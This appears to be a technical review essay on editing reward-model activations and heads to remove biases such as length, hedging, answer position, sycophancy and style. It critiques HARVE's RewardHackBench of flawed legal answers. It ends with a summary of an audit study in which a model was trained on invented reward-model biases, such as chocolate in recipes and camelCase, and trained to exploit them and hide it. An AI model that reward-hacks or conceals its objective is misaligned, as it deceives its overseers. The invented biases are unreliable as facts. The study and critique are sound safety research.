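To remove difference-of-means directions p_1 to p_K, each of length one, from an activation h, Fein and colleagues compute

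h_null = h − α Σ (p_k·h) p_k.

With one direction and α = 1, this is ordinary ablation. When there are several directions, the Gram-Schmidt procedure first makes them perpendicular, because otherwise the parts they share would be subtracted more than once. Setting α to 0.5 leaves half of each component, and 1.5 leaves half with the sign reversed. Because the head is linear, making the same change to w_r instead would give the same scores.

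Part of the result follows from the algebra. On the texts used to build a direction, the average difference between the two sets is d·p, where d is its length before rescaling. Projection turns this into

d·p − (p·(d·p))p = 0,

so the average score gap between the two sets disappears, whatever the sets contain. Two arbitrary piles of text would give the same result. Useful evidence has to come from new questions, new wording or effects that the construction doesn't guarantee. Fein and colleagues did use separate questions for building and testing.

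### Length

For the length test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, 100 times. Fein and colleagues kept one right answer (171 words on average) and one wrong answer (184 words) per problem, and had the same model expand the right one to an average of 477 words. The length direction is the average activation for the verbose right answers minus the average for the concise ones. By their standard, a reward model should choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right one is concise or verbose. The table shows how often each reward model chose the right answer before and after the edit.

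| Reward model | Concise right answer | Verbose right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. It performs at chance when the answers are of similar length, so its 83.7% score reflects a preference for longer answers rather than mathematical ability. The edit removes the advantage it gets from length.

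The four newer models have the opposite problem and penalise verbosity, after training on data curated to discourage it. AllenAI scores the wrong answer higher 19% of the time when the right one is concise and 44% when the right one is verbose. Removing the direction recovers most of the lost accuracy for AllenAI and the two Qwen-based models, but Skywork-Llama improves by only 2.1 points.

Some of the penalty could be for mistakes that the rewriting model introduced. If so, the length direction would also carry information about mistakes, and removing it should have lowered accuracy on concise answers. In the newer models that accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points, so mistakes are probably not the main cause. Clumsy, padded prose could still explain the penalty.

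The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 ordinary answers to each GSM8K question, the average correlation between length and reward within a question was between −0.02 and +0.03 for these four models. The evidence for overcorrection is therefore limited to answers expanded to nearly three times their original length.

### Hedged answers and stated confidence

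The uncertainty direction is built from hedged and plain versions of the same answer. Fein and colleagues want a reward model to rank a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. Across four question sets, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy in ranking it above a plain wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After the edit, the penalty was between −3.6 and +1.8 points.

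Building and testing used the same template, so a penalty near zero largely follows from the algebra. It is more informative to split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the right answer above the wrong one when neither was hedged. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, Skywork-Llama originally scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version on 98.8% of the questions it ranked correctly and 87.2% of the others. After the edit, those figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. The preference for plain answers now depended much more on whether the model ranked the answers correctly, which the construction does not guarantee. Perhaps hedging also dilutes the effect of the answer itself, making good answers score a little lower and bad ones a little higher.

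The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the plain version 60.8% of the time on questions it had ranked wrongly.

Fein and colleagues also tested the direction on RewardBench 2, where responses express uncertainty in many ways. They found 257 pairs in which the edit changed the preferred response and asked GPT-5.1 to rate each response's uncertainty from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the originally preferred ones. The effect is small, but it shows that the direction responds to more than one sentence template.

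A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A calibrated model should favour high confidence on questions it can answer and lower confidence on the rest. For each removal strength, the table gives the correlation between the preferred confidence level and whether the model ranked the right answer first.

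| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but more than halved it for the two Llama-based models. In the Llama-based models, the confidence directions evidently carry useful information as well as bias. A developer would have to choose α separately for each model and check that choice on new questions.

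### Answer position

A reward model should also be equally accurate wherever the right option appears in a list. For multiple-choice questions, Fein and colleagues built a direction for each position from A to D. For options listed in a sentence, they contrasted right answers listed first with right answers listed last. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models favoured the first over the last.

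The edit helped DeBERTa most. On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. AllenAI's fell from 10.8 to 7.9, but Skywork-Llama's stayed at about 7.6. When the options were written in a sentence, Skywork-Llama's gap between first and last position fell from 24.3 to 19.1 points on maths, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rose from 3.3 to 5.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The label "low-complexity bias" doesn't fit position well for several of these models.

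### Accuracy, selection and training after the edit

Removing any of these directions, or several together, lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by at most 2.3 points in any model, within the five-point limit that Fein and colleagues set. That limit is generous, since the scores of the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard span about five points.

In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. About three quarters of the gap therefore came from a direction built from hedged and unhedged answers. That is far more than hedging could plausibly account for, so the direction probably also contains a good deal of general quality, as Nadaf's confidence and hedging vectors seem to.

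The size of the gap matters in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start from the standard objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under that objective gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β),

where π_ref is the starting policy, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing every score by four has the same effect as making β four times as large. A reward model can therefore keep its rankings after an edit and still train a noticeably different policy.

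Fein and colleagues ran a test closer to actual use, best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses to a prompt. They used N = 64 and built new length directions for this test, so it does not show whether the original maths direction transfers to other tasks. On new GSM8K questions, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models averaged 69.4% both before and after.

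On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, editing improved the choices of four of the five reward models, according to an automatic comparison that adjusts for length. The edited AllenAI model's choices won only 46.2% of the time, significantly less than half, even though editing moved the model's correlation with length closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011.

Correlations between score and length can mislead when they are pooled across prompts. On AlpacaEval, a rival method that adjusts scores using one length curve fitted across all prompts reduced the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average correlation among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-N compares, rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Fein and colleagues' plots for RewardBench 2 also pool prompts, so the same caution applies. In those plots, removing the maths length direction cut DeBERTa's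 correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised AllenAI's from 0.37 to 0.44. They interpret the rise as reversing overcorrection, but it could equally reflect differences in quality or differences between prompts.

Penalising one bias during training can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy using Skywork-Llama's scores minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because shorter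 answers left less room for reasoning.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful repair from an overcorrection or a shift to another bias, even if the true rewards are known. In their proof, only the starting policy changes, and everything measurable on the test set stays the same. Training then moves the policy towards different responses, which the test set doesn't represent. The experiment shows why an edited reward model needs a trial in training, with confidence and sycophancy measured alongside length. But it used an explicit length penalty, so it doesn't show that projection would make a policy overconfident.

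### Sycophancy

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a line to the question in which the user suggests an answer. Their direction is the average response that agrees with the suggestion minus the average response that gives another answer. On questions the reward model can answer unaided, it should always favour agreement when the user is right and never when the user is wrong. The unedited models favoured agreement with wrong suggestions between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time, and with right suggestions between 60% (DeBERTa) and almost 100% (AllenAI) of the time.

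The edit reduced agreement with wrong suggestions only slightly, from 44% to 38% on average over the five models and four question sets. For AllenAI on multiple-choice maths, such agreement rose from 76% to 89%. On questions that the models got wrong unaided, agreement with right suggestions fell much further, from 51% to 27%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals.

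The loss of helpful agreement is weak evidence for that conclusion. If a model can't answer a question on its own, an edit that removes the user's influence will necessarily make it benefit less from correct suggestions. The small fall in harmful agreement is more informative. The models could already answer those questions, so removing the user's influence completely should have brought harmful agreement close to zero.

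Part of the problem may be how the direction was built, because its template doesn't separate right suggestions from wrong ones. If the suggestions were random picks from four options, about three quarters would be wrong, and the "agreement" direction would also partly represent wrongness. Removing the direction would then discard information that the reward model uses to reject false claims. Building it from equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions would avoid this.

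### Writing style

The test for writing style measures whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that a particular language model would be likely to write. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues calculated the log-probability per byte of each of 4,800 responses, then subtracted the median across the other nine models. A high value means the response is unusually typical of that model. They then correlated these values with the rewards; ideally, the correlation would be zero.

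The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but they were larger for some models. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork-Llama's correlation with Llama-2-7B's style was −0.21, while DeBERTa's was +0.16. A reward model's familiarity with its base model is not enough to explain these preferences, since Skywork-Qwen-0.6B slightly disfavoured text typical of its own base, Qwen3-0.6B.

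These correlations may partly reflect quality. If better responses also happen to be more typical of Qwen2.5, a reward model whose rewards don't depend on style would show the same pattern. Fein and colleagues don't report rewards after removing a style direction, so they support their claim that this bias is resistant only with an argument that style is entangled with content and a separate classification test.

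### What a failed removal shows

The classification test is iterative null-space projection. The researcher trains a linear classifier to separate two classes of activations, removes the direction it used, and trains a second classifier on what remains. If one direction held all the linearly readable information, the second classifier should do no better than chance. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example from one class above a random example from the other, which is 0.5 at chance.

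| Distinction | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Wrong or right agreement | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Fein and colleagues present these results as independent support for their two categories, but the results fit the categories poorly. Removing one direction lowered style to about 0.54 in four of the five models, whereas length, supposedly a simple bias, was still readable at 0.77 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

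The agreement row separates agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, whereas the sycophancy edit separates agreement from disagreement. The low values suggest that the last layer does not distinguish right from wrong agreement consistently across questions. The layer must still carry some relevant information, because Skywork-Qwen-8B's score is a linear function of its activations, and the model favours agreement 96% of the time when the user is right and 24% when the user is wrong.

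The distinction may be clearer at an earlier layer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate directions for agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones in the language model Qwen3-30B. The two directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The directions partly realigned from layer 30. Adding the direction for false agreement increased agreement with false claims while barely affecting agreement with true ones. The team found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to the family that two of the five reward models build on.

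Those experiments tested language models, mostly on simple arithmetic and factual claims, and reward-model training may rearrange the later layers. Even so, the results offer a plausible alternative to the idea that sycophancy is too complex for a linear edit. If removing a direction at the last layer does not eliminate sycophancy, then that one direction, built from one contrast, does not carry the whole effect there. The concept could have a clean direction at an earlier layer, or occupy several directions at the last one. Fein and colleagues say that their categories describe which biases respond to the edit, not how the model represents them.

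Similarly, a successful removal shows only that deleting the direction reduces the bias. The direction may also contain other things, as the shrinking score gaps suggest.

### Adding a bias to clean inputs

Adding a direction tests something different from removing it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a direction in language models used as judges, which read an answer and write a score from 1 to 10 instead of passing an activation to a reward head. They inserted misleading cues into answers without changing their substance. One cited reviewers who found the answer unhelpful, another added "citation needed" markers, and a third described the answer as unreviewed AI output. Human raters shown both versions judged them equal in quality, but the model judges gave lower scores to the answers with cues.

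In Llama-3.1-8B, the team built each direction from pairs in which the cue had lowered the score by at least two points. They added the direction to clean answers and subtracted it from affected ones, tuning the strength while requiring at least 93% of outputs to be valid scores. The table shows how far the score distribution moved, in points, when the cue was in the text and when they added different directions to clean answers. The last column shows how much of the cue's effect went away when they subtracted the direction, with held-out results in brackets.

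| Cue | Cue in text | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 62% (54%) |
| Poor reviews | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 61% (51%) |
| Unreviewed AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 52% (45%) |

Adding the direction reproduced the bias with about twice the effect of the cue itself. Subtracting it removed only about half of the shift on held-out examples, although Xu and colleagues describe the scores as restored to near baseline. When they required the edit to preserve the ranking of answers more closely, it removed only 38% to 45% of the shift.

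The addition experiment shows that moving an activation along this direction is enough to lower the score. It does not show that the cue depends on this direction to have its effect, and Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient.

Subtracting a direction doesn't test whether it is necessary for a bias, because the subtraction can reverse the bias even when the bias acts through something else. Suppose a judge's score is 6 + x + y, and that a clean answer has x = y = 0. A misleading cue changes x to −2, lowering the score to 4. Lowering y by 2 in the clean answer also gives 4, and raising y by 2 in the affected answer brings it back to 6. Changing y therefore reproduces and reverses the bias, although the cue acts only through x.

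The real directions come from differences between affected and clean answers, so they probably capture part of how the cue changes the score. But another cue's direction produced about 40% to 45% of the effect, so these vectors also partly lower scores in general. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score would offset that much of the bias, however the cue worked.

Projection comes closer to testing whether a direction is necessary, because it removes only the activation's existing component along that direction. But at a reward model's last layer, the average gap between the contrasting sets always lies along their mean difference, so necessity is guaranteed for the texts used to build the direction and can only be tested on other texts.

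For the judges, Xu and colleagues already have the matched answers needed for a better experiment. They could replace only the affected answer's component along v with the component from its clean version:

h_new = h_affected − (v·(h_affected − h_clean))v.

If the score recovered, the cue's effect would depend on that component. If it stayed low, the cue would be acting through other directions, or through several routes, each enough to lower the score on its own.

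## Editing the reward head against reward hacking

Fein and colleagues removed bias directions from the activation that enters the reward head. *HARVE* (June 2026) instead edited the head's weight vector w_r. For the same directions, the two edits give the same scores, so the main difference is where the directions come from. Fein and colleagues contrasted texts with and without a bias, while *HARVE* used pairs in which the worse response had already fooled the reward model.

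### A benchmark of convincing bad answers

The team built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a "hacked" one containing one of 13 types of flaw. Three types fake authority through made-up sources, heavy legal jargon or irrelevant citations. Two break the reasoning by leaving out part of a legal test or reversing the burden of proof. Three please the user or play safe by favouring the outcome the user seems to want, replacing the substance with disclaimers, or dropping caveats such as "likely" and "generally". In two, the response answers a different question, and in the last three, fluent writing hides a mistake.

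The first eight types make up 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and three law students reviewed the pairs under attorney supervision. The hacked answers average about 1% more words than the sound ones. Their token counts match less closely because legal citations use many tokens. In the training pairs, answers with extra citations were 28 to 43 tokens longer on average. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of instruction following.

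Matching the length of two answers doesn't guarantee that they differ in only one way. In the published example about a tenant facing eviction, the sound answer includes advice to file a court response on time, attend hearings and seek legal aid. The hacked version adds an invented case but also drops that advice, even though the question was about procedural steps. GPT-5-mini also wrote every hacked answer in the legal pairs, so its writing style could help distinguish them from the sound ones. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting would cancel much of that difference.

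The team tested eight reward models on 967 held-out pairs. The table shows how often each model gave the sound answer the higher score, overall and for three of the flaws.

| Reward model | All types | Made-up sources | Missing legal elements | Stripped caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen (0.6B) | 67.5% | 33.9% | 58.6% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 70.0% | 93.5% | 45.7% | 74.3% |
| GRM (3B) | 74.1% | 43.5% | 67.1% | 21.4% |
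| Skywork-V2-Llama (3B) | 82.8% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 71.0% | 90.3% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 84.1% | 85.5% | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 71.8% | 83.9% | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 79.9% | 98.4% | 61.4% | 77.1% |

GRM scored the sound answer higher in only 15 of the 70 pairs (21.43%) where the other answer had its caveats removed. This fits the penalty for hedged answers that Fein and colleagues found in other reward models. But the weaknesses vary a lot between models. The smallest Skywork model usually scored answers with made-up sources higher, while InternLM2-20B almost never did. Six of the eight models scored the sound answer higher in every pair where the other answer reversed the burden of proof.

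### Building the edit from fooled pairs

For each reward model, the team chose as targets the three or four legal flaws on which it did worst in a training set of 157 pairs. Each target type k has about 20 training pairs. The team kept only the fooled pairs, those in which the model scored the hacked answer higher, and averaged the differences in final activation:

v_k = mean over fooled pairs of (h_hacked − h_sound), rescaled to length one.

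Between 3 and 20 fooled pairs went into each direction, with an average of nine. The directions for different flaws overlap, so the team used singular value decomposition to find perpendicular unit vectors u_j that span the same space. This serves the same purpose as the Gram-Schmidt step in Fein and colleagues' method. For any vector x, the part that lies in this space is

Px = Σ (u_j·x) u_j,

and the edited head is

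w_new = w_r − αPw_r.

Projecting the activation instead would replace h with h − αPh. The score, apart from the constant b, would then be

w_r·(h − αPh) = w_r·h − α(w_r·Ph) = w_r·h − α(Pw_r·h) = w_new·h.

The middle step works because w_r·Ph and Pw_r·h both equal Σ (u_j·w_r)(u_j·h), so each response gets the same score under either edit. In the three-dimensional example from earlier, w_r = (1, −1, 1) and v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), so full removal gives w_new = (1/3, −4/3, 1/3). The response with activation (1, 2, 2) scores −1.67 and the one with (3, 1, 1) scores 0, the same scores they got when ablation changed the activations.

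The equivalence holds only at the input to the head. Projecting before the final normalisation, or at an earlier layer, would also change the computation that follows, and in general no single edit to w_r could reproduce that effect.

### How strong the edit is

Each v_k lies inside the edited space, so Pv_k = v_k and

w_new·v_k = (1 − α)(w_r·v_k).

The edit therefore multiplies the hacked answers' average lead on the fooled training pairs by 1 − α. At α = 1 the lead disappears, and above 1 the sound answers lead on average. Fein and colleagues used α = 1 everywhere except in their test of stated confidence. *HARVE* uses a value above 1 for all eight models, from 1.10 to 2.50. These values reverse a component of w_r, although *HARVE* describes the edit as removing one. At 1.25, the head penalises each direction a quarter as strongly as it used to reward it. At 2.50, the value for RM-Mistral,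 the penalty is one and a half times the original reward.

The team varied α from 0 to 3. Accuracy on RewardHackBench generally rose at first, but at high strengths the models could lose accuracy on it or on RM-Bench. For any pair, with Δh = h_sound − h_hacked, the sound answer's lead is

w_r·Δh − α(Pw_r·Δh),

which is a straight line in α and can cross zero only once. Suppose a hacked answer leads by 2 points, 1.6 of which come from the edited space. The edit corrects that pair once α passes 1.25. If a sound answer leads by 2 points, 1 of which comes from the same space, the edit spoils that pair once α passes 2. Accuracy falls when newly spoiled pairs start to outnumber newly corrected ones.

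Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of edit strength in *BiasReducer*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers. They edited the heads of five reward models to reduce their dependence on one attribute, such as length or confidence. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split rose by an average of 1.3 points at α = 0.5 and 7.7 points at α = 1. They then chose a strength for each attribute, allowing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs to fall by no more than two points. For an 8-billion-parameter version of GRM, this limit reduced the gain on the hard split from 22.8 points to 9.2, presumably because full removal lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than two points.

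### Head editing against added preference data

For comparison, the team fine-tuned each reward model on the RewardHackBench training pairs mixed with ordinary preference pairs. The table shows the version that used more ordinary pairs, which did at least as well on the target types in every model.

| Reward model | α | Target types, original | Target types, fine-tuned | Target types, edited | Other types, original → edited |
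|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% |
| GRM (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5% | 54.3% | 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1% | 76.9% | 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% |
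| FsfairX (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% |

The team reports that editing raised accuracy on the target types by 21.1 points on average, 13.7 points more than fine-tuning did. The rows above give larger averages, 24.0 and 16.6 points. Editing did better than fine-tuning on the target types in all eight models. The team also reports that editing improved accuracy on the other types in every model, but it fell in three. Fine-tuning did slightly better on these other types, with an average gain of 2.2 points against 1.0 for editing, and did not lower accuracy in any model.

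Fine-tuning may have done worse partly because the training was so short. The team combined the 157 training pairs with 471 or 785 ordinary ones and trained small adapter matrices for three passes, keeping the reward head frozen. With batches of 16, this gave only about 120 or 180 updates. The larger mixture contained no extra hacked pairs, so its better results suggest that the shorter run stopped too early, although the ordinary pairs may have helped too. The gains also ranged from 1.8 points for Skywork-V2-Llama to 16.6 for RM-Mistral. The team tuned the edit's strength for each model but used the same learning rate for all of them. Tuning the learning rate and the number of updates as well would make the comparison fairer.

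The team reports an average gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench as evidence that the edit preserves general ability. The individual results again have a higher average, 5.3 points, and RM-Mistral alone accounts for about half of that. But the team used only the hard split, where the wrong answer has the better formatting. A model that overcorrects for style does well there, as Skywork did after the overly strong edit in *SteerRM*. RM-Mistral gained 20.7 points with the strongest of the eight edits, so its accuracy on the easy split would be particularly useful. The team also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so the benchmark isn't an independent test. Results were also uneven within the hard split. GRM's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics.

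Liu and colleagues compared edits with a different form of fine-tuning, which builds extra training pairs from an existing preference dataset. On JudgeBiasBench, a test of superficial biases, combining several edits raised accuracy by 6.9 points on average and fine-tuning raised it by 4.6, but fine-tuning did better for two of the five reward models. On 1,000 pairs of real chatbot responses, the edits raised accuracy by 18.0 points and fine-tuning by 4.8. In each of those pairs, the response people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred, so a model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. The edits clearly reduce the preference for long answers, but this test can't detect whether they make a model favor short answers too strongly.

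### What the fooled pairs show

The team argues that fooled pairs are better than ordinary ones for finding what a reward model wrongly rewards. Their evidence is the cosine between w_r and the average difference between hacked and sound answers. It averaged −0.05 when they used all the training pairs for a target type and +0.24 when they used only the fooled ones.

The positive sign follows from how the team selected the pairs. A pair counts as fooled only if

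w_r·(h_hacked − h_sound) > 0.

The average of positive numbers is positive, so w_r·v_k must be positive whatever the texts contain, and all 31 directions were bound to have a positive cosine. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to select cases and then to draw conclusions about them.

Noise could produce a cosine as large as 0.24, though selection doesn't guarantee one. If the differences between paired answers were random and spread evenly over 100 dimensions, including the direction of w_r, averaging nine pairs selected this way would typically give a cosine of about 0.23. The real differences may occupy more or fewer dimensions, which the team could check from the stored activations.

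GRM's results for stripped caveats don't have this problem. The hacked answer fooled the model in all 20 training pairs, so selection excluded none of them and the cosine was 0.33 either way. This is good evidence that GRM rewards something about those rewrites. For disclaimers, by contrast, InternLM2-1.8B's cosine was −0.54 over all 20 pairs and +0.28 over the eight that fooled the model. On average, then, this model strongly disfavours answers that replace the substance with disclaimers, and the hacked answers in those eight pairs probably scored well because of something else about them. The cosine over all pairs was negative in 17 of the 31 cases.

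This objection doesn't apply to the improvement on held-out pairs, because the team did not use those pairs to build the directions. A random disturbance would tend to push accuracy towards 50%, but accuracy rose to 86%, so the directions must capture something that separates new hacked answers from sound ones. That could be the intended flaw, GPT-5-mini's writing habits, or missing content such as the tenant's legal advice. Accuracy improved much less on the LLMBar pairs, which the team did not create with GPT-5-mini. It rose by an average of 5.7 points on off-topic answers and fell by 1.1 on answers whose polish hides mistakes.

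A control experiment could measure how much selection contributes. The team could take pairs of equally good answers, arbitrarily label one answer in each pair "hacked", keep only the pairs in which that answer scored higher, and build an edit from them. Any gain on RewardHackBench from that edit would come from selection rather than from the flaws.

Liu and colleagues find the directions and set the strengths using the covariance between the activation and a learned measure of each attribute across ordinary responses, so they don't need to select fooled pairs. When they used differences between chosen and rejected responses instead, the average gain on RM-Bench's hard split fell from 6.2 points to 2.3. They did not test directions from fooled pairs.

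### Style and the rest of the direction

The team also tested whether their directions mainly represent style. They computed a style direction s by taking the average activation of the longest quarter of a set of sound answers and subtracting that of the shortest quarter. Its average cosine with the hacking directions was 0.40. They then split each hacking direction into a part along s and a perpendicular remainder. On the target types, removing the style part alone lowered accuracy by an average of 0.81 points, while removing the remainder alone raised it by 5.32 and removing the full direction raised it by 16.67.

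Because the full direction had a much larger effect than the other two combined, the team concludes that reward hacking comes from directions that interact. But a linear head leaves no room for interaction. If c is the cosine between v_k and s, and q_k is the remainder, then v_k = c·s + q_k and

w_r·v_k = c(w_r·s) + w_r·q_k.

For the average fooled difference, removing style takes away the first term, removing the remainder takes away the second, and removing v_k takes away both, so the effects on the score add up exactly. The effects on accuracy need not add up, because accuracy changes only when a ranking reverses. Suppose style and the remainder each contribute 0.5 points to a hacked answer's lead, and the sound answer has an advantage of 0.1 points that the edit doesn't touch. The hacked answer then leads by 0.9. Removing either contribution leaves it ahead by 0.4, so accuracy doesn't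 change. Removing both improves accuracy because it puts the sound answer ahead by 0.1.

The results for style also vary widely between models, from −15.4 points for InternLM2-1.8B to +8.6 for GRM. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the average would be +1.3. So style probably contributes to GRM's mistakes, while the style direction in InternLM2-1.8B carries information that helps it choose correctly.

The team argues that s represents more than length, because the difference between paired answers along s has an average correlation of only 0.20 with their difference in token count. But the team had matched the answers for length, so there was often little variation in length to correlate with s. For made-up sources, where the hacked answers averaged 36 to 44 tokens longer, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.74 in the two models for which the team reports them.

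### Training a policy on edited rewards

HARVE did not train a policy on any of the edited reward models, a limitation the paper acknowledges. This matters because editing the head changes both how the scores rank responses and how widely they vary. In experiments, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the most accurate reward model was not necessarily the most effective for training, and that rewards that varied too little also hindered training.

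Liu and colleagues did run this test with their own edits. They used the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral to train two small language models with group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the models' responses to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Average words |
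|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edit prevented most of the growth in response length that the original reward model caused in Qwen, without lowering quality in either policy. The fall in sycophancy is less certain because it amounts to four responses for Qwen and eight for Llama. The judge also marked responses that expressed more certainty than their evidence supported, but Liu and colleagues don't report the results. Those results would be especially useful because the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested made a policy more confident as its answers got shorter.

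## What a reward model audit can show about hidden objectives

A reward model audit examines the scores that train a policy. A hidden objective is a goal that the policy itself pursues but does not disclose, and that its developers did not intend. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a case in which the policy's objective differs from what the scores reward. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. "Belief" here means information that a network has absorbed and that affects what it writes.

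### Planting beliefs about reward models

The team invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring Python code with camelCase variable names, penalising responses that recommend seeing a doctor, and preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is out of place. A language model wrote paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that presented these biases as fact, and the team trained Haiku on the documents. Haiku then believed the biases were real but exploited them about as often as it had before.

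The next stage trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases. The team fine-tuned it on about 70,000 example responses that exploited those biases, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually had the 47 biases but not the other five. One of the 47 was a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to get the model to admit what it was doing, so it learned to conceal this.

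A model that shows 47 rewarded behaviours may have learned each one separately. The five held-out biases test whether it learned something more general. One of them was a supposed preference for poems that end with verses about the poem itself. The training examples never showed the model exploiting these five biases, but it exploited them increasingly as training on the others continued.

A second test used biases that appeared in none of the documents. The team gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a bias of reward models, such as a preference for needless code blocks, and asked about a different article. They measured how often the answer showed the bias, then subtracted the rate when the article attributed the same kind of preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The difference was near zero before the second stage of training and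 rose during it, so the model had not just become more suggestible. Versions of the model trained without the documents showed much less of this behaviour, so the planted beliefs caused much of it.

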